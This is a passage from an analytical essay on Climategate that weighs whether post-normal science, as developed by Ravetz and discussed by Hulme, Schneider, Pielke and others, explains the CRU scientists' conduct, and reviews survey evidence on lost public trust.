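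In 2005 Tony Blair, then prime minister, asked scientists at a climate conference in Exeter what level of greenhouse gases was "self-evidently too much". Hulme complained in *Something to clear the air* (2006), a book review, that Blair had turned to science for a weapon to use at the 2005 G8 summit. In the *Guardian* article, Hulme wrote that truth-seeking alone would never reveal a self-evidently dangerous level of climate change. Near the end, in the sentence that became notorious, he wrote that scientists and politicians "must trade (normal) truth for influence" to offer any insight into the question.

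Hulme probably meant that scientists who want to help decide how much damage from warming is too much have to stop presenting the answer as a scientific finding, though his words by themselves look like advice to lie. Researchers can estimate what three degrees of warming would do to wheat harvests, but whether the damage is "too much" depends on whose losses count and what people would give up to prevent them.

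In the next sentence of the article, Hulme asks scientists to "reveal fully the values and beliefs they bring to their scientific activity", which supports this reading. A reading list for a British debate, reproduced in the blog post *science and politics of climate change* (2007), quoted that sentence but left out the one about trading truth. Hulme had also taken a strict line in a letter to *The Times Higher* in early 2006, accepting advocacy and opinion as a necessary part of public debate but asking that they not "masquerade as science".

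Hulme's wording was still careless. He should have said that scientists who state both what they measured and what they value lose the authority to settle the whole question without giving up any truth.

The article had a mixed reception. The journalism blog post *"Post-normal science," global warming, and the implications for journalism* (2007) called it refreshing and thought-provoking. The STEPS Centre's *Climate Change & the Appliance of Science* drew attention to it while dismissing Avery's book as denial. But within days a conservative blogger took Hulme to mean that people should find the truth by asking who had paid for a study and whether its author held appropriate values. Hulme had described such questions as things people fight about in a post-normal dispute, not as a test of whether a claim is true.

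### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Skeptics had been using another quotation in the same way for much longer. In October 1989, *Discover* magazine printed a remark by Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist who often spoke to the press. He said that scientists who wanted public support had to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He added that each of them had to decide the right balance between being effective and being honest.

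The shortened version usually stops there. It leaves out Schneider's opening, in which he said that scientists are ethically bound to tell the whole truth, including the doubts and caveats, and his last sentence, "I hope that means being both." He was describing a conflict between two duties, which he called a double ethical bind. He later recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer publications that include the caveats missing from a short interview.

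The missing sentences show that Schneider was not recommending dishonesty. But the word "balance" is still a problem because it suggests that a scientist might give up a little honesty to be more effective.

Schneider made the remark before Funtowicz and Ravetz had introduced the idea of post-normal science, so whatever he meant, it can't be evidence that the idea had corrupted anyone. Scientists already felt a tension between caution and campaigning.

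### The charge that quality had replaced truth

On 31 October 2009, less than three weeks before the CRU files appeared, an anonymous blogger who signed as ScientistForTruth published an essay called "Climate change and the death of science". It blamed Ravetz's theory for leading climate research away from the search for truth, and drew heavily on Hulme's writings. Ravetz reprinted an essay making this kind of criticism, probably this one, in his 2011 paper. Critics were therefore making the charge before the emails appeared, and the emails seemed to confirm it.

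James Delingpole, the columnist who had popularized the name Climategate, took the charge to a wider readership in *The Spectator* that February. *'Post-normal science' is perfect for climate demagogues* (Delingpole, 2010) began with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be refutable by observation. Delingpole claimed that temperatures had stopped rising in 1998, that this refuted the theory of man-made warming, and that a "powerful and unscrupulous cabal" had refused to admit it. He blamed Ravetz for persuading scientists that they owed a duty to "quality" instead of truth, and said that Ravetz used "quality" to mean something like rhetoric, the ability to manipulate evidence for political ends.

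The claim about 1998 was weak even at the time. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had made that year exceptionally hot, so it was a poor starting point for a trend. Every year since 2014 has been hotter than 1998.

Delingpole relied mainly on Hulme, whom he quoted as writing that climate change was not a problem "to be solved" but an idea people could use to rethink their political and personal projects. Delingpole took this as an admission that climate change was an excuse to advance an agenda while claiming scientific authority for it.

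Hulme's complaint was nearly the opposite, that campaigners hid behind scientific authority. The Register (2009) reported that he thought climate change was too complex to solve and saw it as a cultural idea as much as a physical phenomenon. He also told the site that science had monopolized the debate for too long. His example was a 2007 protest against a third runway at Heathrow, where marchers waved a research paper at the television cameras.

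Richard D. North, a British writer on environmental issues, answered the column point by point in *Popper, Khun and Ravetz don't sink climate scepticism* (North, 2010). He said Delingpole was wrong to suppose climate scientists thought nobody could ever prove them wrong. He also doubted that the science needed a grand paradigm that a revolution might overthrow. Its central claim is fairly simple, that adding carbon dioxide to the air tends to warm the planet. Whether people can now observe that warming is a separate question, and which current effects it explains is less certain.

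Delingpole used post-normal science only against people he already opposed. North did not much like the idea either and conceded that it might be "windy talk", but he pointed out that Hulme had applied it to both sides. If scientists have cultural prejudices they are slow to notice, so do scientists who hate the consensus.

The critics' argument can be put better than Delingpole put it. Ordinary science tests predictions against measurements, a standard that no scientist controls. Funtowicz and Ravetz wrote that in policy disputes, invoking truth as the goal of science was "a distraction, or even a diversion from real tasks", and proposed quality as the guiding principle. They described quality as contextual, meaning that it depends on what people need the information for. If a government needs public support for cutting emissions, a simple, alarming graph may serve that need better than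 an accurate one with wide error bars. If usefulness is the standard, a scientist can replace a true story with a useful one and believe they have done their job well.

Jones's 1999 brochure cover shows why this worried people, because a policymaker might have found the graph useful even though it was misleading.

### What Ravetz meant by quality

Ravetz answered that he had given up a particular ideal of Truth, with a capital T. Explaining the purpose of his theory, he listed three beliefs that he thought science students absorb without being told: that science is a "truth-machine" that makes no errors, that it supplies facts ready for use, and that every problem has one correct answer, "precise to three significant digits". He wanted to free people from this faith. Someone can reject all three and still think a temperature reconstruction should be as accurate as possible.

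His earlier work with Funtowicz also gave quality a much more definite meaning than Delingpole's. In a 1990 book they proposed that scientists advising governments should attach five pieces of information to any important number:

- the numeral itself;
- its unit;
- its spread, or range of error;
- an assessment of how far the figure deserves trust;
- its pedigree, a rating of how people produced it.

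The last item, pedigree, matters most here. If one team estimates a temperature from hundreds of thermometers and another from a few dozen trees, both may report an error of a quarter of a degree. The spread is the same, but the second estimate has a weaker pedigree because it assumes that trees responded to warmth in the same way for centuries. Anyone using this notation for the 1999 graph would have had to mark the point where tree rings gave way to thermometers. On this test, the graph was low-quality information, however persuasive it looked.

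Delingpole misunderstood what Ravetz meant by "quality". Ravetz was partly responsible, because he used the word for several things, including the fitness of information for a purpose and the morale of the people who produce it. Willis Eschenbach, a regular writer for Watts Up With That, was still asking about the term in early 2011, and Tallbloke published Ravetz's essay on quality to help answer him.

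Readers of Curry's blog discussed that essay and its companion on truth under *Lisbon Workshop on Reconciliation. Part VII*, and some of their arguments were among the better ones on the subject. A reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of science objected that Ravetz had confused quality with importance. He argued that scientists can control how carefully they work, but whether the result matters depends on what they find. He also thought the climate dispute did not require a new concept of truth. He wrote, paraphrasing Descartes, that the possibility that a belief is false is not evidence against it.

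Another reader compared scientists with witnesses in court. Witnesses misremember and shade their stories, and courts have procedures to deal with this, but nobody concludes that witnesses should stop swearing to tell the truth. The comparison is hard to answer. Ravetz had good reasons for wanting procedures such as declared uncertainties and outside review, but those reasons support using them alongside a commitment to truth rather than in place of it.

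### Bray's mockery

Dennis Bray's irritation deserves more attention than Delingpole's because Bray had helped bring post-normal science into climate research. In May 2010 Bray wrote that he and von Storch had only meant, in their 1999 paper, to observe that climate scientists saw high stakes and high uncertainty, and that they had never adopted post-normal science as a new method. He said others had since treated it as "a panacea for all that ails the world", when at best it was "an insight, nothing more".

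Much of his post is mockery. He asked whether facts had ever been certain and, if so, why anyone had needed science. He also cited the First World War and the influenza of 1918 as earlier periods of upheaval, in reply to Ziauddin Sardar, who had announced the arrival of "postnormal times". These jokes apply more to Sardar, who had borrowed the term and stretched its meaning, than to Ravetz.

Bray had also surveyed climate scientists, asking how far their field had remained value-neutral on a scale from 1 (to a great degree) to 7 (not at all). The average answer was close to the middle, at 4.23 in 1996 and 4.29 in 2003, and had not changed significantly by 2008. The 2008 survey also asked whose opinions should have priority in adapting to climate change and in reducing it. The scientists consistently wanted control to remain mostly with science, rather than with business, politicians or the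 public. Bray wondered whether this was "a post normal issue without post normal science".

These answers weaken Delingpole's case, because scientists who had converted to Ravetz's theory should have wanted a larger role for the extended peer community, and the respondents didn't. But the survey recorded what they thought should happen, not how they behaved, so it can't rule out that some bent their findings to suit a policy.

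One of Bray's readers raised a different objection, that the theory treats uncertainty and stakes as separate dimensions even though uncertainty about a danger can itself make the stakes look high, as with mad cow disease or the millennium bug. If so, a scare could make an issue appear post-normal before anybody knew whether the danger was real. This is a good reason not to apply the label quickly, though uncertain dangers sometimes turn out to be serious.

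Bray (2015) was no less critical in *PNS and Chinese Science*, concluding that post-normal science in its current form was about power and control, and that as a unified concept it resembled Swiss cheese.

### Culprit and ally

Other skeptics welcomed Ravetz. In the same month as Delingpole's column, Smith (2010), in *Extraordinary Essay on The Fall of 'Global Warming' Science*, urged his readers to study the essay Ravetz had written for Watts Up With That. He thought it put the emails in context and explained the collapse of the IPCC and its "consensus". Delingpole attacked Ravetz without mentioning that essay, so his readers did not learn that Ravetz, the cabal's alleged philosopher, had just accused climate scientists of corruption on a skeptic blog.

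The two uses of Ravetz depend on opposite claims about the CRU researchers. He accused them of practising normal science when their problem called for something else, and Smith recommended his account as an explanation. Delingpole accused them of abandoning normal science on Ravetz's advice. A skeptic could think Ravetz's theory harmful and still accept his criticism of the CRU, but one who also accepted Delingpole's accusation would have to explain how the same scientists had both ignored the theory and followed it.

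### A looser insult

By 2011 some skeptics were calling almost any bad behavior post-normal. In the discussion on Curry's blog, Steven Mosher, who had co-written a book about the emails, accused the climate scientist Eric Steig of recommending that a rival paper use a statistical method he knew was problematic. "Now, that is Post Normal Science," he wrote. Others on the thread disputed the accusation. One reader replied that such conduct, if it had happened, was just old-fashioned bad behavior and needed no new philosophy to explain it.

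Another comment there quoted a Watts Up With That reader who thought climate scientists only needed "plausible deniability". On this view, scientists had become interested in uncertainty because temperatures had not risen as expected, and they referred to post-normal science when discussing it. Skeptics had demanded for years that scientists admit uncertainty, but a scientist who did so in Ravetz's vocabulary could now look evasive to them.

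The term continued to annoy people. Curry (2016), in *Science on the verge*, wrote that whenever she used "postnormal science" on her blog, she could count on a number of people to "wig out". Religious conservatives also used the term. Beisner, in *New Developments in Climate-Change Battles Illustrate the Difference Between Science and "Post-Normal Science"*, treated post-normal science as one symptom of the West's turn away from the biblical worldview, which he considered the basis of rational inquiry.

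A more recent example comes from Paul Macrae, a Canadian former journalist. Skeptics were again circulating an article he wrote in about 2024 when Steven Novella, an American neurologist who writes about pseudoscience, answered it in two posts in November 2025. *Is Climate Science "Post Normal" Science?* (2025) defended the idea of scientific consensus, and *Is Climate Science "Post Normal" Science – Part II* (2025) discussed Macrae's definition of post-normal science. Macrae had written that post-normal science rests on quality as judged by peer communities and not ultimately on empirical data. He equated such quality with "consensus", and consensus with "informed guesses".

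Delingpole had accused post-normal scientists of manipulating evidence for political ends, whereas Macrae thought they lacked proper evidence. The change may be less recent than it looks, since the article is a republished chapter from Macrae's book, and one chapter isn't enough evidence of how skeptics in general now use the word.

Macrae's equation also gets the history backwards. Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed extended peer communities because they did not trust expert agreement alone to guarantee quality, and van der Sluijs criticized the IPCC for negotiating a consensus before it advised governments. The theory supports one of the skeptics' complaints about the IPCC, but Macrae used its name for what the skeptics were complaining about.

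Novella didn't correct this, because he was defending climate science and had no particular interest in Ravetz. Neither post mentions him, since by then people could argue about "post-normal science" without referring to its inventors. Novella answered that all science involves inference and judgment, including science about the future, which makes predictions that can fail. He cited a review that found climate models published since 1973 had generally projected later warming well. That is a good reply to the claim that climate science has no empirical test.

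### What was fair in the criticism

The critics were wrong to say that Ravetz told scientists to manipulate evidence, but right that he had not said clearly enough what should happen when accuracy and usefulness conflict. Information can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. For example, a rough estimate of flood risk may justify building a sea wall without being precise enough to set its height. But persuading the public is also a purpose, and the phrase "fitness for purpose" doesn't exclude it. Ravetz could have removed most of the difficulty by adding that no purpose excuses a statement the scientist knows to be misleading. His demand for openness about uncertainty implies this, but hostile readers were unlikely to infer it.

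Critics who saw politics in the theory also had grounds for doing so. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, called the extended peer community an "essentially political idea" and placed it at the core of post-normal science. He was concerned with who has a legitimate say in judging the science that governments use, which is a political matter in any democracy, but this doesn't imply that politics should determine temperature readings.

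In 2010, Bray asked what happens when the values of a few conflict with those of the many, and who decides. Funtowicz and Ravetz had given no rule for excluding campaigners who wanted science to serve their cause. A skeptic could reasonably fear that climate activists would fill the extended peer community, just as climate scientists feared that skeptic bloggers already had.

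## Did post-normal thinking turn climate scientists into advocates?

Several scholars made a more careful version of Delingpole's charge. They thought post-normal science could lead researchers to mix their values into their findings without saying so, but they did not accuse anyone of making up a warming trend. Explaining Climategate this way requires showing that the CRU researchers were advocates and that post-normal science led them to become so.

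### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who studies how governments use research, supplied much of the vocabulary in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, which describes four roles a scientist can choose. The example of a coastal town is invented.

| Role | What the scientist does | In a town that floods |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes findings without regard to any decision | Measures the sea level and leaves residents to find the paper |
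| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Tells the council how likely a two-metre surge is |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | Campaigns for a sea wall |
| Honest broker | Sets out the range of options and their effects | Compares a wall, raised houses, insurance and moving inland |

Pielke considered all four roles legitimate. An oceanographer who says she wants the wall because she thinks it is wrong to make families move is an open advocate, and residents can weigh her values against their own. She becomes a stealth advocate if she tells them the science requires a wall. Even perfect measurements cannot show that a wall is better than moving, because that depends on cost, fairness and how attached people are to their homes.

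Pielke contrasted two kinds of politics. When a tornado is approaching, everybody wants to survive, so good information about its path nearly settles what to do. People who disagree about abortion disagree about values, and research will not bring them together. According to openDemocracy's *Two faces of denial*, his complaint about climate science is that it treats "abortion politics" as "tornado politics". If scientists claim that the evidence settles which policy to adopt, people who dislike the policy have a good reason to attack the evidence.

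The disputed emails fit this description poorly, because their writers were mostly defending a result and one another rather than a policy. In July 2005 Jones told John Christy, a skeptical colleague, that he would like to see climate change happen so that the science could be proved right, whatever the consequences. "This isn't being political, it is being selfish," he wrote. He may have been playing down his politics because he was writing to Christy, but a campaigner for emission cuts would be unlikely to express that wish.

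The clearest advocacy in the files is less well known and dates from late 1997. Before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate a climate treaty, Hulme and other European researchers collected signatures for a statement supporting early cuts in emissions. One of them, Joseph Alcamo, advised against checking what the signatories had published, because he thought only the number of names would matter. Tom Wigley, a former director of the CRU, was appalled. He told the authors that they had distorted the IPCC's view, and that scientists who let their personal views color the science have a duty to say so.

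Wigley was accusing them of stealth advocacy ten years before Pielke's book. The statement was open about the policy it favored, but Wigley objected to its borrowing the IPCC's authority to support that policy. By 2007 Hulme was himself asking scientists to reveal their values, much as Wigley had asked him to do.

Krauss and colleagues wrote that climate change became "a mission for open or stealth advocates", but did not say who these advocates were or how many there were. The 1997 statement shows that some existed, but not that Jones, Mann or Briffa were among them.

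Scientists may also drift into stealth advocacy because of what others expect of them. Lynda Walsh, a scholar of rhetoric, argued that American society asks scientists to speak on policy but forbids them to move from facts to values, so they state facts in a way that implies the policy. She traced this expectation to the years after the Second World War, decades before anyone wrote about post-normal science. Sujatha Raman and Warren Pearce, who study science and public policy, discuss her argument in *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (2020).

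### The scholarly charge

Jörg Friedrichs, a political scientist, came closest to blaming post-normal practice directly. In a 2011 article in *Futures* he compared climate scientists with researchers on energy supply, who were then debating when world oil production would peak. He considered both subjects post-normal. He thought climate scientists had extended their peer community and become stealth advocates, while energy experts had done neither and had kept their reputation for neutrality.

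This argument is better designed than most about Climategate because it includes a comparison. Its weakest premise is that the two fields faced similar problems, which lets it attribute the difference in their reputations to how their scientists behaved. Times Higher Education's *The Future Is Not What it Used to Be*, a review of the book Friedrichs published two years later, objected that he conflated two kinds of uncertainty. Predictions of warming rest on well-understood physics, at least on the largest scales, whereas predictions of oil supply depend on prices, inventions and discoveries, and nobody knows when the peak will come. Climate scientists may have sounded the alarm because they had firmer grounds for it.

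Friedrichs also did not consistently describe the advocacy as stealthy. According to a passage that Alice Friedemann, an American energy writer, posted under the title of his book, mainstream climate scientists have "openly embraced" a political role. The passage adds that established energy experts have only a "veneer" of disinterested competence, and that alarmists in energy research are still considered cranks. A field can look neutral because it has marginalized the people who disagree, so a neutral reputation is weak evidence that its members keep their values out of their work.

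Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe, who study policymaking, criticized the theory's ambitions in a 2011 article about what they called activist environmental science. Ravetz and Funtowicz had presented post-normal science as a remedy for the ills of the industrial system, which they thought existing science had helped to cause. Wesselink and Hoppe compared this promise with research on how governments make policy and doubted that the theory could fulfil it, since a new way of judging evidence does not by itself give anyone the power to change industry.

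Their criticism depends on judging the theory by its most ambitious promise, but someone can want outsiders to check a flood forecast without believing that this will reform industrial society. The critics also use "activist" to describe the theory and the researchers drawn to it, and Jones and Briffa showed no sign of wanting to extend their peer community.

Peter Weingart, a German sociologist of science, had questioned whether the theory was new as early as 1997. He thought it offered no new account of knowledge and repeated a German debate of the 1970s about "finalization", the claim that outside goals can steer a science once its basic theory is mature. He made a similar complaint about other fashionable descriptions of a new kind of science.

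If Weingart was right that scientists were already doing what post-normal science described, the idea probably didn't turn them into advocates. Naming an existing practice can still have an effect, though. A researcher who feels guilty about shading the evidence might feel better after learning that a philosopher has a respectable term for it. Weingart's argument can't exclude this, but critics would still need to find a researcher who reasoned that way.

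### What climate scientists said in the 1990s

Bray and von Storch had collected some evidence before the quarrel began. In 1996 they mailed a questionnaire to 1,000 climate scientists in Germany, the United States and Canada. About 40% replied, and Bray and von Storch also interviewed leading scientists in each country. They asked how good climate models were, how well scientists understood the climate, and how urgently society should respond. They published the results in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* in 1999.

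Almost all the respondents thought the models had limited skill. They also agreed that nobody could yet specify the damage climate change would do. Yet they thought scientists knew enough to justify starting to reduce emissions. North American scientists trusted the models less than Germans did and saw less urgency. Bray and von Storch concluded that the scientists' advice came partly from knowledge and partly from value judgment.

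They were surely right about that, but the combination of answers is less suspicious than it may look. A homeowner can't say when a fire will start or what it will destroy, but she still buys insurance, and how much she pays for it depends on how much she dislikes risk. Scientists who recommended early cuts were making the same kind of judgment, which becomes stealth advocacy only if they present it as a finding. The survey could not measure whether they did. The 60% who did not reply may also have held different views.

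The survey's date is a problem for critics of post-normal science. Scientists were mixing knowledge with judgment in 1996, before Bray and von Storch applied the term to them.

### Ordinary science, seen from inside

Ravetz and his critics both thought something had gone wrong with climate science. Marianne Ryghaug and Tomas Moe Skjølsvold, Norwegian researchers in science and technology studies, set aside the question of whether it had. In *The Global Warming of Climate Science* (2010), they analysed all 1,073 emails in the first batch as a "written conversation", a rare record of scientists preparing together for a public controversy. They found researchers assessing rivals' work, persuading colleagues to support their own, and slowly reaching fragile agreements. Some disputes continued through more than a decade of messages.

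Much of the argument was about method, which Ryghaug and Skjølsvold explained with the "experimenter's regress." Scientists often judge an experiment by whether it gives the right answer, but on a new question the experiment may be the only way to find it. Tree-ring reconstructions have this problem, so researchers must convince one another that the method is sound and that they are competent to use it.

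rasmus (2011), a climate scientist who posts under that name on RealClimate, welcomed the result in *The obvious answer* but disliked the language. He objected to the statement that scientific facts are "made and not just discovered", pointing out that atoms existed before anyone knew about them. He guessed that Ryghaug and Skjølsvold meant facts that scientists have accepted as established, which would leave little to argue about. He also said he had asked for the computer code behind a study linking the sun to the climate, and that its authors had refused. If so, people on the other side also withheld code.

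This study is the closest reading of the emails that any of the four explanations rests on, but it cannot show that the conduct was ordinary. That would require comparison with the private mail of scientists in other fields, preferably less contentious ones. Ryghaug and Skjølsvold also took the "trick" email as probably describing a way to connect two kinds of data. The method did connect them, but readers of the 1999 brochure could not see where.

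In *The legacy of climategate* (2012), the German sociologist Reiner Grundmann compared what social scientists had written about the affair and found that it ranged from apologetic to highly critical. He thought some of his colleagues avoided looking closely because the subject was so political. He may be right about some of them, but Ryghaug and Skjølsvold had a defensible reason for not judging the researchers, since people who start by asking who was guilty tend to skip the dull emails.

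### A scandal made by expectations

Raman and Pearce asked why emails like these caused a scandal in the first place. They reviewed 184 items, among them academic articles, blog posts, official reports and broadcasts, which they found through two academic databases and the archives of their own research projects. They identified three assumptions that people on both sides shared:

- A scientific consensus justifies a climate policy, so damage to the consensus damages the policy.
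- Scientists earn belief by being open with one another and checking each other's work.
- The public's part is to receive the results and trust them.

Skeptics and climate campaigners both accepted the first assumption. A campaigner who says that the science justifies action has accepted that bad science would remove that justification. On this account, the emails caused an uproar because so many people had based a whole policy on the reputation of researchers who had never expected that responsibility.

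If people's expectations of scientists caused the scandal, the same emails should have caused less trouble where those expectations differ. *Extract from Chapter 50 Climategate* (2013), from Hulme's website, makes the general point that a performance that earns scientists credibility in one culture may fail in another. Raman and Pearce noticed that nearly all their material came from English-speaking countries and suggested that Climategate was not necessarily a global event. This is weak evidence, since a search for an English nickname will mostly find English texts.

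Their account explains some of the conduct, though it explains the reaction better. Tim Barnett, who led a chapter of the IPCC's 1995 report, said its scientists had to work hard to keep caveats that the IPCC wanted deleted. The Oxburgh panel noted that discrepancies between tree-ring and thermometer data appeared in the research papers but were sometimes left out of the summaries. If governments want one clear answer, scientists will feel pressure to supply it, and that pressure leads to things like a brochure cover that shows no join between the two kinds of data.

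### Testing the emails against Merton's norms

Grundmann preferred to judge the researchers by four norms of science that the American sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942, before any of these theories existed. Under these norms, scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it, treat findings as common property (which Merton called "communism"), keep self-interest out of their work, and subject every claim to organized scrutiny.

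In a paper that Curry (2012) quoted at length, Grundmann concluded that the exposed scientists had broken all four by favoring allies, keeping data to themselves, acting strategically, and trying to stifle critics. He added that they had wanted above all to spread the political message of their research and advance their careers.

There is strong evidence that the scientists withheld data, but on the other norms Grundmann treats a varied group as if its members all thought alike. Raman and Pearce point out that Wigley put the scientific benefits of releasing data ahead of protecting the consensus, and that Stephen Schneider, in the same emails, favored publishing data sources and methods, though not personal computer code. Briffa doubted his own field's early data. Most scientists want successful careers, and the emails can't show that this motive outweighed a sincere belief that the critics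 were wrong. Grundmann was not entirely an outsider, since he had helped set up a blog with von Storch, who had quarrelled with the CRU group over the hockey stick.

In a later chapter, Grundmann took up a defence that would excuse nearly everything. Joseph Ben-David, a sociologist sympathetic to Merton, had argued that the norms weaken during a scientific controversy, when nobody expects scientists to be dispassionate. He wrote that they then withhold findings, judge rivals from prejudice, and act "like litigants" who want a convincing case more than the truth.

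Grundmann rejected this, and his best argument is the reaction to the emails. If nobody expected scientists to follow norms in a dispute, the emails would not have caused outrage, and the accused would not have defended themselves in moral terms. Jones told Parliament that he had "obviously written some really awful emails". Scientists also penalize each other informally. Raman and Pearce cite a study of a later quarrel about tree rings, in which other tree-ring researchers shut Mann out for "uncivil scepticism". In the same quarrel, one respected scientist came to regard Andrew Montford, the skeptic who had attacked the inquiries, as a civil critic.

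When Grundmann and his co-author Nico Stehr dismissed Merton's norms as mythical in 2000, Merton replied that a norm is not a myth just because people sometimes break it, and that what matters is how often they do. The claim that the emails show ordinary science also depends on how common the conduct in them was. Bray and von Storch later surveyed climate scientists about Merton's norms and found general support for them, along with a tendency to withhold results until publication, guard ownership of data, and judge work by its author's status. Keeping data back was therefore fairly common in the field, but nobody has shown that it was common to ask colleagues to delete correspondence.

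### Four explanations compared

The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect in the emails, and what gives it the most trouble.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What it struggles with |
|---|---|---|
| Too little post-normal practice (Ravetz) | Researchers hide uncertainty from outsiders and accept criticism only from specialists | Refusing to share data also broke the rules of normal science |
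| Too much post-normal practice (his critics) | Researchers put usefulness to policy above accuracy and bring in outside allies to help judge the science | They wanted fewer outside judges, and some voiced doubts that did not help the cause |
| Ordinary science seen from inside (Ryghaug and Skjølsvold) | Rivalry, persuasion and doubt, as in any contested field | The request to delete emails |
| Public expectations (Raman and Pearce) | Fairly unremarkable emails and a very large scandal | Some of the emails were not unremarkable |

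Ravetz and his critics make opposite predictions about outsiders, so the emails can help decide between them. The researchers fought against an extended peer community, as their refusals to share data show. A critic could reply that they kept out opponents while welcoming environmental campaigners, and the 1997 statement shows that some climate scientists did work for a political cause. But its organizers collected signatures from scientists and did not ask campaigners to judge anybody's data.

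The 1999 brochure does fit the other half of the critics' prediction, that usefulness would replace accuracy, but it fits other explanations just as well. Advertisers, charities and drug companies all learned to make untidy graphs look simple from sources other than philosophy.

### Did the theory reach the CRU?

None of the disputed emails mentions post-normal science. The critics who made the charge quoted Hulme and Ravetz to show what the theory said and Jones and Mann to show what scientists had done, but they did not produce a message or paper in which Jones, Mann or Briffa appealed to the theory. A thorough search of all the emails and the three men's publications would be a better test, but nobody seems to have published one. Even that search could miss the theory's influence if the scientists had absorbed its ideas without naming it.

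Post-normal thinking could have reached the CRU's scientists through Hulme, who knew them from working there in the 1990s, before he founded a climate policy centre at the same university. But his *Guardian* article appeared in 2007, after most of the disputed conduct, including the 1999 graph and the campaign against *Climate Research*. The worst of the deletion emails came later, in 2008.

The dates do not completely rule out an influence from post-normal science, because Funtowicz and Ravetz published their best-known article in 1993 and the released emails begin in 1996. Jones could have seen Bray and von Storch's survey article, which appeared several months before he wrote about the decline, in a journal that climate scientists read. But the article described how scientists mixed knowledge with judgment and did not tell them to hide anything.

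Scientific secrecy is much older than post-normal thinking. Grundmann quotes a sociologist who observed in 1973 that much, if not most, science at the time went on under formal or informal secrecy, for reasons of national security or money. In 1990, Jones published his study of Chinese weather stations, with its missing station histories.

Two researchers who did know the theory supported openness. Schneider, who discussed post-normal science on his website, was among those who argued in the emails for publishing data sources and methods. Hulme publicly called for more openness as soon as the emails came out. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and Hulme had helped organize the 1997 statement, but their support for openness is the opposite of what one would expect from the critics' account.

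The claim that post-normal thinking caused the scientists' conduct is therefore very weak. Ravetz's account holds up only in its modest form, that specialists' habits failed when they dealt with hostile outsiders. That version is easily combined with the other two explanations. Ordinary rivalry and possessiveness about data account for most of what Jones and his colleagues wrote, and the demand for a clear consensus helps explain why they simplified what they showed to governments. Because policy seemed to depend on that consensus, the emails became a world news story rather than a row among specialists.

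None of this explains the deletion emails very well. A more likely explanation is probably fear of hostile critics, together with the university's failure to make its staff obey the law. Grundmann's emphasis on institutions is helpful here. He thought nobody should rely on scientists being unusually virtuous, and wanted procedures open enough to prevent conflicts of interest. It would have helped, for example, to have an information officer whom Jones could not win over in half an hour.

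### What happened where people adopted the theory

A fairer test of whether post-normal science corrupts people is to look at an organization that deliberately adopted it, such as the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency. The agency did so after a scandal in 1999, when one of its statisticians told a newspaper that it relied too heavily on computer models and too little on measurements. According to *Post-Normal Science in Practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency*, the agency took advice from the founders of the theory and in 2003 introduced written guidance on assessing and communicating uncertainty. Guidance on involving people outside the agency followed in 2007.

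The agency responded to an accusation of false certainty by telling its staff to state their doubts, which is nearly the reverse of what Delingpole would have predicted. People from inside the agency helped write the study, so they had some interest in making the agency look good. The guidance did not prevent the agency from supplying the IPCC's 2007 report with the false statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure was 26%, with another 29% at risk from river floods, and the agency published a correction in 2010.

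John Turnpenny, a policy researcher at the University of East Anglia, defended the theory's use in *Lessons from post-normal science for climate science-sceptic debates* (2012). He thought the public argument about climate change had shrunk to a heated and simplistic dispute over scientific details, although institutions, ideology and personal beliefs also shape how people define the problem. He thought post-normal science could bring in other kinds of expertise and add another check on quality. He also found reactions to the theory useful because they reveal what people think science is for. He did not consider the theory sufficient on its own and proposed combining it with political science, policy analysis and human geography.

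Turnpenny was asking people to argue about values openly, which is close to what Pielke wanted from scientists who take a side. Advocates could still use a wider argument about values to get around inconvenient data, as a skeptic might object. But the further check on quality works at least some of the time. In 2018 Nicholas Lewis, a British critic of mainstream climate estimates, found errors in a *Nature* paper on how much heat the oceans had absorbed, and published his criticism on Curry's blog. The team acknowledged the problem, and *Nature* retracted the paper in 2019.

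## Do scandals and advocacy cost scientists public trust?

Many climate scientists believed that Climategate had permanently damaged public trust in them, and many avoid political statements for fear of losing trust. Surveys from before and after the emails were released can partly test the first belief, and experiments can better test whether the fear is justified. In the United States, the emails seem to have reduced trust mainly among people already inclined to doubt scientists. Open advocacy reduces trust slightly in some experiments and greatly in others, depending on what the scientist argues for and who is listening.

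### Who lost trust in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2012), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*. They surveyed American adults twice through the same nationally representative online panel. The first survey, in October and November 2008, had 2,164 respondents. The second had 1,001 and took place around New Year 2010, about six weeks after the files appeared.

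Between the two surveys, the share of people who said global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who attributed it mainly to human activities fell from 57% to 47%. Trust in scientists as a source of information on the subject dropped nine points to 74%. Scientists were still trusted far more than weather reporters (56%), President Obama (51%) and the mainstream media (36%).

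In the second survey, only 29% of Americans said they had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at least a little. Of those who had followed it, 53% (about 13% of all adults) said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists, 43% said it had made no difference, and 5% said they now trusted them more.

Loss of trust differed sharply by politics. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. In a regression by Leiserowitz and his colleagues, age, sex, education, income and race together explained about 1% of the variation in loss of trust, while party and ideology explained 37%. The best single predictor was an individualistic worldview, which tends to go with opposition to government intervention. The researchers compared the affair to an inkblot test, in which people's answers reveal as much about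 them as about the blot.

These answers are people's own accounts of how the story affected them. Somebody who had never trusted climate scientists could still tell a pollster that the emails had reduced her trust. Pollsters also asked only 236 people about the story's effects, which gives a margin of error of about six points. The survey took place before any of the inquiries had reported, so it could not show whether their findings restored anyone's trust.

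### The recession, the parties and the snow

Most of the fall in belief probably had other causes, because much of it came before the emails became public. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether there was solid evidence that the earth was warming. The share who said yes fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009, a month before the emails' release. Pew's question was worded differently from the one Leiserowitz's team asked, so the matching percentages are a coincidence.

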